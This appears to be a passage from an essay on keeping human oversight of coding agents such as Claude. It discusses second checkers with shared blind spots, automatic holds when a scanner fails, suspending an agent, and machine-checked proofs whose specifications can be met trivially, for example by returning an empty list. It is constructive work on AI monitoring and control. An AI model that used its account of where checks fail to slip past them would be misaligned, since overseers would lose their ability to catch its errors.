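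There is also some evidence that people can direct and judge work they couldn't have done. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 coding sessions. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. People in every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks, and those with more expertise in the subject got more work out of Claude with each instruction. For example, a biologist who can't program may well recognise an impossible growth curve. But success in this study means that people achieved what they set out to do, and the same biologist could easily miss a security hole in the code.

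Checking involves several skills. Gan and Gan give the example of ICLR, a machine-learning conference where reviewers assess papers and area chairs reconcile the reviews. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions grew by about 60% and the number of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs grew by only 32%. A laboratory could likewise have many people who can spot a suspicious result but very few who can settle a disagreement about it.

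An experiment could test how much writing code helps reviewers stay good at checking it. A company would randomly assign experienced reviewers to spend two hours a week writing code unaided, two hours checking code unaided, or no time on either, and test everyone on both skills after six months. If the writing group finds errors as well as the checking group, practice at writing carries over to checking. If only the checking group maintains its ability to find errors, the company can stop asking people to write code for the sake of oversight. Until someone runs the experiment, it is sensible to spend most practice time on checking and some on doing the work, especially diagnosing faults.

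### Safeguards that rely less on human practice

Gan and Gan point out that a human reserve is only one way to cope when an automated check fails, and that an organisation may need little or no reserve if something else protects it in time. They find no general reason to maximise the human share of the work.

**A second checker** helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of errors. Out of 1,000 errors, the first misses 100. If the second is independent, it misses 10 of those, but if it shares half of the first one's blind spots, it misses at least 50. This is a concern when Claude reviews code that Claude wrote. The finding about past incidents came from bugs in code that engineers had written, and Claude might catch a smaller share of its own mistakes. An organisation that relies on two checkers needs to test each one alone on the same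 errors and count how many both miss. It also needs people who can decide which checker is right when they disagree.

**Delay** works when a decision can wait for a better reviewer, such as a repaired checker or an outside expert. But the backlog can last long after the failure is fixed. If agents submit 1,000 changes a week and the checker is down for two weeks, 2,000 changes build up. A repaired checker that can handle 1,500 a week would need another four weeks to clear them, unless the company also pauses its agents. The hold has to be automatic, because code can still compile when the scanner has failed to analyse it, and unchecked changes could go out unnoticed. People also need to be able to identify the few changes that can't wait and review them unaided.

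**Suspending the service** removes the need to check new work, provided that users can manage without the service. A company can probably go a month without an agent that drafts marketing copy, but it can't do the same with an agent that keeps a hospital's records system running. Someone has to notice that the agent's work has gone wrong, have the authority to stop the agent and know how to restart the service safely. If a drill shows that stopping the service would cause serious harm, the company still needs a human reserve or a second checker.

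**Machine-checked proof** is the strongest of these safeguards where it applies. A proof checker confirms that every step in the proof of a formally stated claim follows from the rules and assumptions. People can therefore rely on a proof written by an AI even if it is too long for anyone to follow, but they have to check that the formal claim is the one they wanted. For example, a specification might require only that a sorting program return a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet it, because the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input. Reading specifications is therefore the skill overseers need to keep. Proof helps much less with questions that nobody can fully state in formal terms, such as whether an experiment measured the right thing.

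### Letting a skill go

An organisation may decide that nobody needs a skill any more. The surgeon Nabil Chehade worried less about the loss of open surgery as technology improved. He told Tanner that "history repeats itself" and that people are smart enough to find solutions but have to work towards them.

Some engineers at Anthropic argue the same about programming. One thought that worrying about getting rusty assumes coding will someday go back to how it was before AI, and doubted that it would. Others compared the change to the move to higher-level programming languages, after which most programmers no longer managed a computer's memory by hand. The comparison is good for routine coding but weaker for oversight. A compiler translates precise instructions by fixed rules, while an agent has to interpret a vague request, and someone still has to notice when it misunderstands.

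People can safely let a skill lapse when another method covers the failures they would have needed it for and doesn't fail at the same time as the AI. A backup model in the same data centre won't help in a power cut, but one from another supplier might. A company could test that backup by switching off its main agent for a week. If the backup keeps the service running and people can still judge its changes, engineers can reasonably stop practising routine coding by hand. If they end up searching for a fault that neither model can find, they still need to practise debugging.

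One engineer was happy to let his coding skills fade because they "could come back if they ever needed to". He may be right, since people in early studies of typing and similar skills relearned them faster than they first learned them. But relearning takes time, and a company that counts on it needs to be able to delay changes, suspend the service or use another checker until its engineers are ready.
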